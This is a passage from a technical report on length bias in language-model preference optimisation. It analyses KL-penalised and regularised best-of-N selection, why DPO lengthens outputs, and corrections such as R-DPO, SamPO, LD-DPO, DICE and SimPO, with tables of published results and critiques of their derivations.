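The expression in square brackets is the deterministic rule's score. At β = 0.0001, a candidate that scores 0.001 below the best is about 22,000 times less likely to be selected, so the stochastic version should make nearly the same choices as the deterministic rule with the same β, except in near-ties. With OASST on AlpacaFarm, its win rate should have been about 47.7%. The tuning grid included this β, but tuning selected 20, which gave a win rate of 12.6%. Tuning selected 20, the largest value in the grid, in 11 of the 15 combinations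 and 0.05 in the other four.

Ichihara and colleagues suggest that a β above 20 might improve the results, that the proxies' errors may have been larger than the theorem allows, and that the weak relation between likelihood and reward may have hurt performance. None of these fits the pattern at small β, where the stated objective reduces to maximising the proxy reward. A larger β would only further reduce the reward's influence.

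A fault in the implementation is more plausible, but the published material is not enough to confirm it. One appendix gives the objective without β in front of the divergence. This may just be a misprint, but if the code also left β out, the results would be poor at every β. Numerical overflow is also possible, since exp(R/β) exceeds the double-precision range once R/β passes about 709, and a reward of 0.1 with β = 0.0001 gives R/β = 1,000. The paper's code is due to be released upon acceptance. The public code for the earlier method, CyberAgent AI Lab's *Regularized Best-of-N*, includes instructions only for the deterministic rules, not the stochastic one. Because the failure remains unexplained, it should not count as evidence against stochastic selection in general.

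In the same experiments, a stochastic rule did work when it measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance (described below) instead of the KL divergence. Its win rates ranged from 49.5% to 51.2%, so randomness in the selection was not enough to cause the losses.

### Rewarding length directly

Because the KL-penalised rule favoured short outputs, Ichihara and colleagues proposed a simple rule that pushes the other way:

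choose the candidate with the highest R(x, y) − β/|y|

|y| is the number of tokens. The penalty shrinks as the output grows, so a longer candidate always gains. Most of the effect falls on very short outputs. With β = 20, the penalty is 2.0 for 10 tokens, 0.2 for 100 and 0.1 for 200. Going from 10 tokens to 100 is worth 18 times as much as going from 100 to 200.

The formula is derived from an artificial distribution in which each candidate's probability is proportional to 1/|y|. β times the candidate's distance from this distribution is *added* to the reward. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a policy that always outputs y, it equals 1 minus the artificial probability of y, which leads to the penalty β/|y| once the constants are absorbed into β. Because the artificial distribution favours short responses, rewarding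 distance from it favours long ones. Despite its name, length-regularised best-of-N is therefore a length bonus. It is not a likelihood-based regulariser, because the term contains no reference-model probabilities.

### Closeness in meaning

The other replacement keeps the idea of closeness but measures it by meaning. Jinnai and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability between two outputs costs more the less alike they are. They approximate the reference distribution by the N samples, each with a probability of 1/N. A policy that always outputs y has all its probability in one place, so there is only one way to redistribute it, which is to send 1/N to each sample. The distance is therefore the candidate's average dissimilarity to the samples:

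score(y) = R(x, y) − β · (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(e(y), e(y_j))]

e(y) is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. With β = 0 this is best-of-N. With a very large β it becomes minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which returns the output most similar on average to the other samples. The combined method is MBR-BoN. The two papers differ in name more than in substance here, since Ichihara and colleagues test the same rule under the name Wasserstein-regularised best-of-N.

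An answer does better on the similarity term when the answers that resemble it have a higher total probability. In the example with 900 long answers, suppose that the dissimilarity is 0.1 between any two long answers and 0.5 between the short answer and any long one (invented values). A long answer's average dissimilarity to samples from the model is then about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, and the short answer's is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The similarity penalty is therefore smaller for a long answer, whereas the likelihood penalty is smaller for the short one.

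Jinnai and colleagues tested whether an output's average similarity to the other samples and its log-probability track its closeness to the centre of the samples. They reduced the embeddings to a few components and correlated each measure with the output's distance from the centre. For average similarity, the correlation with 10 components from principal component analysis was −0.84 on Helpfulness and −0.86 on Harmlessness. With two components it was weaker, at −0.57 and −0.61. A machine-translation test with different embeddings gave −0.67 for 10 components. Log-probability, which they tested on AlpacaFarm, was almost unrelated to distance from the centre, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.10 that varied by more than 0.2 from prompt to prompt.

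The figures for average similarity are high partly because both quantities come from the same embeddings. If every embedding has length one, a candidate's average cosine similarity to the samples is the dot product of its embedding with their mean, so candidates that point towards that mean score higher. The low figures for log-probability are more informative, since they indicate that an output's probability is only weakly related to whether its content is typical of the reference model. They do not show that typical content is better, since that depends on the prompt and on how good the proxy reward is.

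### How large are the gains?

Ichihara and colleagues compared both replacements with plain best-of-N. In the table, "length" stands for the β/|y| rule and "similarity" for MBR-BoN.

| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm, length | AlpacaFarm, similarity | Harmlessness, length | Harmlessness, similarity | Helpfulness, length | Helpfulness, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 52.0 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
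| SHP-Large | 50.3 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 62.2 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| SHP-XL | 50.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| PairRM | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 49.9 |

Both rules avoid the large losses of the KL penalty, but most of their gains are small. The average win rate is 51.3% for the length rule and 51.8% for the similarity rule. Ichihara and colleagues say that the length rule never underperformed, though its lowest win rate is 49.9%, just below 50%. The sampling error is at most 1.6 to 1.8 points. Many of the win rates differ from 50% by less than that, but frequent ties with best-of-N would make the error smaller.

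The largest gains come from the SHP models on Harmlessness, where the proxies' rank correlations with the gold reward were only 0.09 and 0.14. Random sampling had a win rate of 52.7% against best-of-N with SHP-Large, and MBR decoding, which ignores the reward, reached 57.4%. Almost any departure from the proxy would have helped there. Without the two SHP models on Harmlessness, the average for the similarity rule falls to 50.6%.

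Jinnai and colleagues also found that the benefit of regularisation depends on how well the proxy agrees with the reward model used for evaluation. SHP-Large and SHP-XL agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.66), and when one was used to select outputs and the other to evaluate them, the best β was close to zero. When outputs selected with SHP-Large were evaluated with OASST or PairRM, whose correlations with it are 0.29 and 0.20, the best β was between 0.1 and 1. Ten prompts were enough to choose a β with which MBR-BoN beat best-of-N, and computing the similarities added about 2 seconds to 134 seconds of sampling.

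The gold reward may itself favour length, which casts further doubt on the length rule's gains. Over all candidates, the correlation between length and the Eurus score was small, at 0.11 on AlpacaFarm, 0.08 on Harmlessness and 0.07 on Helpfulness. Among the five candidates that OASST scored highest, it rose to 0.27, 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. A modest length bonus determines which of these top candidates is selected, and OASST is the only proxy for which the length rule gained at least two points on all three datasets. Among SHP-Large's top five on Helpfulness, the correlation was −0.04, and the rule gained nothing.

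Ichihara and colleagues interpret this pattern as showing when the length rule is effective. The pattern is equally consistent with the rule exploiting verbosity bias in the gold reward model. One exception to the pattern is SHP-Large on Harmlessness, which had a correlation of only 0.10 but the length rule's largest gain, probably because the proxy was so poor. A test that held length fixed, or used human raters instructed to ignore it, would help show whether the rule selects better answers or just longer ones.

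If length were the only link between likelihood and gold reward on AlpacaFarm, their correlation would be about −0.877 × 0.11, or −0.10. The observed correlation is −0.224, so length would account for less than half of it, assuming that the researchers calculated all three coefficients in a comparable way. Length and reward are only weakly correlated overall, so shorter answers are not generally much worse. The heavy losses with the KL penalty would therefore have to come from the extreme, where the rule repeatedly picks one of the shortest of 128 candidates.

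### Selected outputs as training data

The selection rule can also affect models trained on the selected responses. Jinnai and colleagues used MBR-BoN to build preference pairs for DPO. For each instruction, they sampled 128 responses from Mistral and paired the one MBR-BoN selected, as the preferred answer, with the one that had the lowest proxy reward, as the rejected answer. They built a second dataset in the same way, using plain best-of-N to select the preferred answer. They used about 9,700 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 5,000 each from the Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. OASST was the proxy reward model, and they evaluated the trained models with Eurus.

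Averaged over three training runs, models trained on the MBR-BoN pairs scored higher than those trained on the best-of-N pairs, and both scored higher than models trained on pairs from only two random samples. GPT-4o ranked them in the same order on 300 test prompts per dataset, so the result does not depend on one reward model. Its judgements agreed with Eurus's about 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on the other data. Jinnai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the preferred answers being both better and more typical of the model being trained.

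The preference pairs were not built with the KL-penalised rule. Its preferred answers would tend to be short, and DPO would train the model towards short answers as if brevity were part of the preference. A length bonus would bias the pairs towards long answers instead. In either case, the model would learn the selection rule's length bias from the pairs, whatever effect DPO's own closeness term had on length.

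## Why does DPO make outputs longer if likelihood favours short ones?

DPO scores an answer by its log-ratio, which is the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's. When training starts, length bias affects both terms equally, so every answer has a log-ratio of zero whatever its length. After that, the log-ratio measures only how training has changed the policy. Whether those changes favour long or short answers depends mostly on the preference data.

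### Small shifts add up

The log-ratio is still a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats on average, the log-ratio is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 4 nats for a 400-token answer.

DPO's loss depends on the margin, which is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−margin) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

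where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at the start and falls as the margin grows. The table shows what happens to a pair with answers of 400 and 100 tokens when β = 0.1.

| Average shift per token | Margin if the preferred answer is longer | Weight | Margin if the preferred answer is shorter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
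| None (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Preferred +0.01, rejected −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Both +0.01 | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.3 | 0.57 |
| Both −0.01 | −0.3 | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

In the second row, the margin depends on the total number of tokens, not on which answer is longer. Two 100-token answers with the same shifts would have a margin of only 0.2. In the last two rows, training has changed both answers equally per token, yet the margin is not zero.

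The last row may be the most realistic of the four, because DPO often makes both answers less probable. In that row, pairs with a longer preferred answer get about a third more weight than pairs with a shorter preferred answer. This could push a model towards long answers even if both kinds of pair were equally common.

### Longer preferred answers in the data

The simplest explanation for lengthening is that preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. In the Anthropic dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, argues that if preferred answers are systematically longer, each gradient step raises the probability of long answers and lowers that of short ones.

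If this is right, changing the labels should change the length of the outputs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling pairs for DPO, one using GPT-4o as a judge and the other preferring the answer from the larger model. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's verbosity bias was the reason.

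DPO can also make outputs shorter. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO shortened outputs to about 15 words when the preferred answers followed a short template and the rejected ones were long and free-form. So whether DPO lengthens outputs depends at least partly on the data.

The size of the effect is hard to explain. Preferred answers in Park and colleagues' two datasets are only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones, but their DPO models produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

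### How a small bias becomes a large one

A toy model that learns only the probability q of stopping after each token shows how DPO can make outputs longer. The reference model has q = 0.01, so its answers average 100 tokens. The two answers in every preference pair differ by 100 tokens, and the longer one wins with frequency p. Training shifts the log-probability of continuing by s = log[(1 − q)/0.99], so the margin in favour of the longer answer is 100βs. The loss is lowest when σ(100βs) = p, and solving for q gives the corresponding average length, 1/q.

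| How often the longer answer wins | Average length, β = 0.1 | Average length, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 51% | 166 | 109 |
| 52% | 489 | 119 |
| 55% | No limit | 166 |

At β = 0.1, a 52% preference for the longer answer makes outputs almost five times as long. Above about 52.5%, the loss keeps falling as the stopping probability q approaches zero, so the best policy would never stop. The pairs show that raters slightly favour 100 extra tokens, and the model fits this with a constant reward per token. The data do not show where extra length stops helping, and basic DPO does not test this by sampling from the policy.

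A real model can learn that length helps only up to a point, and its training ends well before the loss reaches its minimum, so the toy model overstates the effect. But it reproduces two of Park and colleagues' findings. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers. The answers also became much longer than those in the preference data. In one run, answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data).

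Park and colleagues attribute the lengthening to drift outside the training distribution. They calculated DPO's implicit reward for answers in the preference data and found little or no relation to length. For answers the policy had written itself, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward. They compare this to a policy exploiting a separate reward model on outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

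That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. On the policy's own outputs, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence, which grows with length if the policy differs from the reference model throughout a text, even if only in tone. The implicit reward would then rise with length on those outputs even if the policy had not learned to prefer long answers. Answers in the preference data did not come from the trained policy, so their expected log-ratio need not grow with length. The 30–46% figure shows that differences from the reference model accumulate over a long answer, but not that a preference for length caused them.

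### Do unequal sums cause the lengthening?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that biased data is only part of the cause. (The "KL divergence" in the title is the log-ratio in this report.) DPO overestimates the reward of a longer preferred answer, because its sum has more terms, and underestimates the reward of a shorter one. They conclude that the overestimated pairs contribute more to the gradient and make the model verbose.

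The first step is correct in cases like the third row of the margin table, where both answers have become more probable. The conclusion does not follow directly, because a larger margin *reduces* a pair's weight. However, the bracket in the gradient formula does grow with length, because ∇log π(y | x) is also a sum with one term per token. A 400-token answer has a gradient four times as large as that of a 100-token answer if all the terms point the same way, and twice as large if they are unrelated.

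Long answers therefore have more influence on training, but the label determines the direction: the model moves towards a long answer if it is preferred and away from it if it is rejected. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so if labels had nothing to do with length or content, the two effects would cancel on average. Unequal sums can amplify a bias in the data, but they cannot create one at the first step. They might create one later through the weights, as in the last row of the margin table.

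Lu and colleagues tested their explanation on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, a "long" one in which the preferred answer was always longer and a "short" one in which it was always shorter. They then trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, on each subset separately. The average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the "long" subset and 40.6 after training on the "short" one. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the scores were 37.9 and 6.0. When they used equal numbers of tokens from both answers in each pair, the "short" average rose to 49.7.

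They attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards for short answers. The data effect in reverse could also explain it, since a model trained on pairs where the shorter answer always wins may learn to write answers too short to complete the task. Benchmark scores alone cannot separate these explanations. But the recovery suggests that the way DPO handled the length difference caused most of the collapse, because the pairs had not changed.

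### Does relative likelihood matter?

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation that would bring likelihood length bias back into DPO. They differentiate the loss with respect to the policy's probabilities for the two answers, here π_w and π_l:

∂loss/∂π_w = −β σ(−margin) / π_w

∂loss/∂π_l = +β σ(−margin) / π_l

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred answer's probability, π_w, is π_l/π_w times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability, π_l. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 20, at 0.5 nats per token, the ratio is e^90. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO makes outputs longer because it mainly raises the preferred answer's probability when that answer is longer, and mainly lowers the rejected answer's probability when the preferred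 answer is shorter. Lowering the probability of a long rejected answer doesn't necessarily make the model prefer the short one.

The derivatives are correct, but training does not adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts parameters, and by the chain rule

∇π_w = π_w ∇log π_w

Multiplying the first derivative by this expression cancels π_w, and π_l cancels in the same way. This gives the gradient formula above, in which both answers have the same weight. Lu and colleagues write the gradient in that form, as do Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) in *BA-DPO*. The factor of e^90 disappears because a step in the parameters changes each probability in proportion to its size. The factor arises only when probabilities change by a fixed amount, which is a huge proportional change for a tiny probability.

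*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* makes a similar error. It claims that when the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one, the derivative of the loss is larger in size with respect to the rejected answer's log-probability than with respect to the preferred answer's. These two derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The claim would be true of derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves.

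A much weaker version of the argument holds for single tokens. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2, so surprising tokens have more influence. But these effects add up over an answer instead of multiplying, and they have opposite signs for preferred and rejected answers, so this is another case of unequal sums.

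### A length term in the margin

The four corrections below all date from 2024. Park and colleagues' method, R-DPO, starts from the usual penalised objective and subtracts α for each token from the reward. Solving for the original reward as in DPO gives

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x) + α|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

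The extra term accounts for part of the raters' choice, so the policy does not have to. With α = 0.01 and answers of 400 and 100 tokens, the term is +3 if the preferred answer is longer, which gives the pair an initial weight of 0.05. If the preferred answer is shorter, the term is −3 and the initial weight is 0.95. Without the term, the initial weight is 0.5 in both cases.

Park and colleagues found that R-DPO kept average lengths much closer to those of the fine-tuned model. At the same β, its win rates did not differ significantly from DPO's, as judged by GPT-4. R-DPO did better when they compared models with similar output lengths. With a small β, it wrote answers about as long as DPO's with β = 0.5, but its win rate was close to 20% higher on the dialogue data and close to 15% higher on the summaries. These R-DPO models also had a larger KL divergence from the reference model. Raising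 β is therefore a poor way to control length, because it also restricts changes that improve the answers.

The right α is hard to know in advance. In the toy model with β = 0.1 and a 52% preference for the longer answer, α = 0.0008 would exactly remove the lengthening, and α = 0.01 would shrink the average answer to 10 tokens. Park and colleagues used 0.01 on the dialogue data, and their model's outputs still became slightly longer.

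### Counting fewer tokens

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, makes the two sums equally long. For each pair, it

1. takes the length of the shorter answer, T;
2. draws T tokens at random from each answer;
3. adds up the log-ratios of only those tokens and puts the two sums into the DPO loss.

If both answers have shifted by −0.01 nats per token, SamPO shrinks the 400-token answer's log-ratio from −4 to about −1, the same as the 100-token answer's, and the margin is zero on average. The expected sum is T times the answer's mean log-ratio, so SamPO is close to dividing by length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small model, divides by length outright, using the mean log-ratio in DPO with β = 5 because the summed margin grows with the number of tokens.

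Tulu2-13B-SFT's answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark averaged 262 tokens. Training the model with DPO raised the average to 372 tokens, while training it with SamPO raised it to 339. A GPT-4 model judges the answers on this benchmark. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer answers, was 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. In a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators accepted 72.0% of answers after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO.

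But the effect on length was inconsistent. SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on the dialogue data, averaging 113 tokens against 250, but longer on the Reddit summaries, at 70 tokens against 54. DPO barely changed the output length of Llama3-8B-Instruct (421 tokens before and 422 after), so it does not always lengthen outputs, even when trained on UltraFeedback.

Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the shared length, T. It replaces an answer's log-likelihood with

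Σ log p(y_t), for t up to T, + α Σ log p(y_t), for t beyond T

With α = 1 this is DPO, and with α = 0 the extra tokens do not count. An implementation has to weight the reference model's log-likelihood the same way, or the log-ratios would not start at zero. In the example above, α = 0.5 would give the 400-token answer a log-ratio of −2.5 instead of −4.

Liu and colleagues compared the corrections on three model families, each in a base version that they fine-tuned themselves and a version that its publisher had already tuned for chat. They trained all six models on UltraFeedback. The table gives average output lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval 2.

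| Model | Before preference training | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 |

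DPO lengthened outputs by 8% to 41%, and SamPO removed between a tenth and three fifths of that increase. LD-DPO's outputs were shorter than the original model's in all six cases, and R-DPO's were shorter in five, so with these settings both methods acted as a mild preference for brevity.

LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate for every model, for example 44.0% against DPO's 40.2% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The comparison was slightly uneven, however, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO, the best of which varied by model, but only one setting for R-DPO.

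One of their experiments also raises doubts about their explanation. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, applying the reduced weight only to preferred answers cut the average length from 393 to 352 tokens, and applying it only to rejected answers cut it to 351. If DPO made outputs longer mainly by raising the likelihood of long preferred answers, a weaker push against long rejected ones should have had little effect, or even made outputs longer. A possible reason it shortened them is that the tokens beyond the shared length include the longer answer's end-of-sequence token. Pushing down a long rejected answer also lowers the probability of stopping where that answer stopped, and LD-DPO weakens this effect.

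### Correcting the reward that labels new data

The log-ratio can also be used to create preference pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) present DICE, a method that takes a model already trained with DPO and uses its own implicit reward to rank responses for another round.

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
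2. Score each answer by β times its log-ratio, minus α times its length in characters.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected.
4. Search for the α that brings the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers closest to zero.
5. Mix the new pairs with some of the original preference data and run DPO again, with the current policy as the new reference model.

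Without the length term, preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. With α = 0.023, they were 21 characters shorter. Chen and colleagues attribute the bias to annotators who favour long answers. But the policy generated the answers it scored, and the expected log-ratio on a policy's own outputs tends to grow with length. So some of the gap would probably have appeared even if the original annotators had been indifferent to length.

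The next table shows one round of training on zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, using the original data for half of the pairs. Average length is presumably in characters, like the gap.

| α | Average output length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Doubling α overcorrected and lowered both win rates. DICE's search avoids the trial-and-error training that R-DPO needs, but an average length gap of zero may not be the right target. If longer answers to some prompts are better, balancing the lengths will mislabel some pairs.

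### Later tests

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the size of a correction's effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the data and the training procedure. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tests R-DPO's term in iterative DPO, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own newly labelled outputs. With the best α tried, average length fell only from 1,709 to 1,613 (about 6%). Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average to 1,689.

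*Style-Debiased DPO* reports that SamPO shortened outputs more than DPO did when trained on pairs with short preferred answers. DPO cut outputs to about 15 words, while SamPO cut them to two, leaving only the answer. A method that only removed the influence of length should have shortened outputs less than DPO did. This may be because equalising the sums leaves the difference in content untouched, and here the preferred template and the free-form answers differed in style as well as length.

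Correcting the labels may be more effective. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) leaves the DPO loss unchanged and makes the preference signal less correlated with length. It reports better performance when length is controlled, as expected if the added length comes from the preference data.

Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the raters' bias during training. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a term to the margin, as R-DPO does, but learns the size of that term from the data. They applied it to MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 identified annotators, and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's lengthening, with no loss in judged quality and no larger KL divergence. The other half might come from smaller length differences, which their yes-or-no measure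 does not count, or from the way DPO accumulates shifts over tokens.

They also prove that preference votes cannot be used to determine how much correction is right. If every annotator favours long answers equally, the votes are the same whether the annotators share a bias or length really is part of quality. Someone has to choose the desired behaviour, for example by keeping the reference model's rate of long answers.

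A correction that achieves the desired length can still move the bias to another feature or lower the true reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether this has happened. Detecting it requires sampling from the trained policy and measuring other features as well as length. In a demonstration that used GRPO instead of DPO, they added a length penalty to the reward for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

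## Does dividing by length remove the bias?

Length normalisation comes from machine translation, where beam search compares candidate translations of different lengths. Dividing each candidate's log-likelihood by its number of tokens stops the search from favouring a translation just because it is short.

In preference optimisation, dividing the log-likelihood by length removes its steep fall with length, but the resulting per-token average can still favour long answers, because later tokens are usually easier to predict. Division also changes how strongly training acts on each token, depending on the answer's length. It helps most in methods without a reference model, because nothing else in them offsets the drop in likelihood from each extra token.

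### SimPO

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is the best-known method of this kind. It trains on preference pairs as DPO does but drops the reference model, which cuts run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. The simplest reward without a reference model is β log π(y | x), which contains the whole length bias because no reference term offsets the fall in log-likelihood as responses get longer.

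Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 20, both at 0.5 nats per token. Their log-likelihoods are −100 and −10. With β = 0.1, the margin between their summed rewards starts at −9, whereas DPO's would start at zero. Closing the gap by raising only the preferred answer's log-likelihood would take 90 nats, which means lifting its typical token probability from 0.61 to 0.95. Meng and colleagues argue that a summed reward forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, at the risk of degenerate output.

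If the short answer is preferred, the margin starts at +9. The pair's weight in the gradient is then about 0.0001, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Only pairs in which the long answer is preferred have much influence, so training favours long answers even though the likelihood favours short ones.

SimPO uses the average log-likelihood instead:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

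In the example, both averages are −0.5, so the two rewards are equal regardless of which answer is longer. γ is the target margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair keeps more than half of its maximum weight until the preferred answer's average exceeds the other's by 0.5 nats per token. Increasing γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

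The two components were tested by removing each in turn from training runs on two versions of Mistral 7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

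Removing normalisation lowered scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Without normalisation, the average log-likelihood of held-out answers also correlated strongly with their length, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. CPO, an earlier method that also uses the summed log-likelihood as its reward, produced answers 50% longer than SimPO's on average.

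This is good evidence that a method without a reference model needs some correction for length, but only weak evidence about DPO, which has a reference model. Although the correlation was higher for DPO, its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. Normalisation also doesn't guarantee that answers stay the same length. SimPO shortened the average answer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1,899 characters to 1,825, but lengthened that of Gemma-2-9B-it from 1,571 to 1,833, an increase of 17%.

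Meng and colleagues also defend the average on the grounds that it approximates the quantity that guides generation. DPO's reward often ranks answers differently from the average. In almost half of the training pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had the lower average log-likelihood. The argument fits beam search with length-normalised scores, but it fits ordinary sampling less well, because a sampler draws each token from its conditional probability and never compares the averages of finished answers.

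SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two stayed fairly small anyway, and they attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that, without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### A derivation from a biased judge

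Is there a reason to divide by length beyond the fact that it works? Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers one for preference data labelled by an AI judge. She starts from the observation that such judges tend to favour long answers, and assumes that the judge's reward is proportional to length:

R_judge(x, y) = |y| · R*(x, y)

She wants the policy to learn R*, the reward per token, instead of the judge's total. She then sets R* equal to the policy's average log-likelihood and puts the difference in R* between two answers into the logistic function. This gives SimPO's objective with β = 1 and γ = 0.

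Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the answer. She also notes that R* is not guaranteed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if the judge's reward does.

An average log-likelihood is never positive, so multiplying it by length gives a judge's reward that falls as answers get longer, contrary to the premise. Adding a constant c to R* fixes this. For example, with an average log-likelihood of −0.5 nats per token and c = 1, the judge's reward is 0.5 per token and grows with length. The constant cancels when the loss compares two answers, so the objective stays the same.

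The derivation therefore supports normalisation when verbosity bias multiplies quality by length. R-DPO instead assumes that the bias adds a fixed amount per token. Real judges may follow neither rule, and human labellers' bias may differ from theirs.

Malladi's title refers to another problem. Z(x), the normalising constant in DPO's derivation, is a sum over all possible outputs, and it may be infinite if output length has no limit. This cannot happen if the reward is bounded, but it can if the reward grows with length. If the reference model stops with probability 0.01 after each token and β = 0.1, a reward bonus of just over 0.001 per token makes Z(x) infinite. Capping output length keeps Z(x) finite, but the optimal policy then writes answers close to the cap.

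### What the average gives up

After dividing by length, a sequence log-likelihood is no longer the log-probability of the answer. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. At 0.5 nats per token, this mean is about 0.61 for every typical answer. There are roughly 22,000 typical answers of 20 tokens, so their values sum to about 13,000, whereas the probabilities of distinct answers can't sum to more than 1.

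The loss of a proper probability also breaks the link with the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the true reward is |y|ρ(x, y), so that ρ is a reward per token as in Malladi's derivation. Solving the standard penalised objective for ρ gives

ρ(x, y) = (β/|y|) log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + (β/|y|) log Z(x)

In ordinary DPO, the last term is the same for both answers and drops out. Here it depends on length. With β = 2 and log Z(x) = 5, it is 0.5 for a 20-token answer and 0.1 for a 100-token answer. A length-normalised DPO loss leaves the term out, so the policy that minimises it is not in general the solution of the penalised objective, even for a reward that is proportional to length. The error vanishes when the answers are equally long. The token-mean KL penalty has the same weakness, and so, approximately, does SamPO, which is close to dividing by length. (LD-DPO departs from the exact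 solution in a different way, by giving some tokens less weight.)

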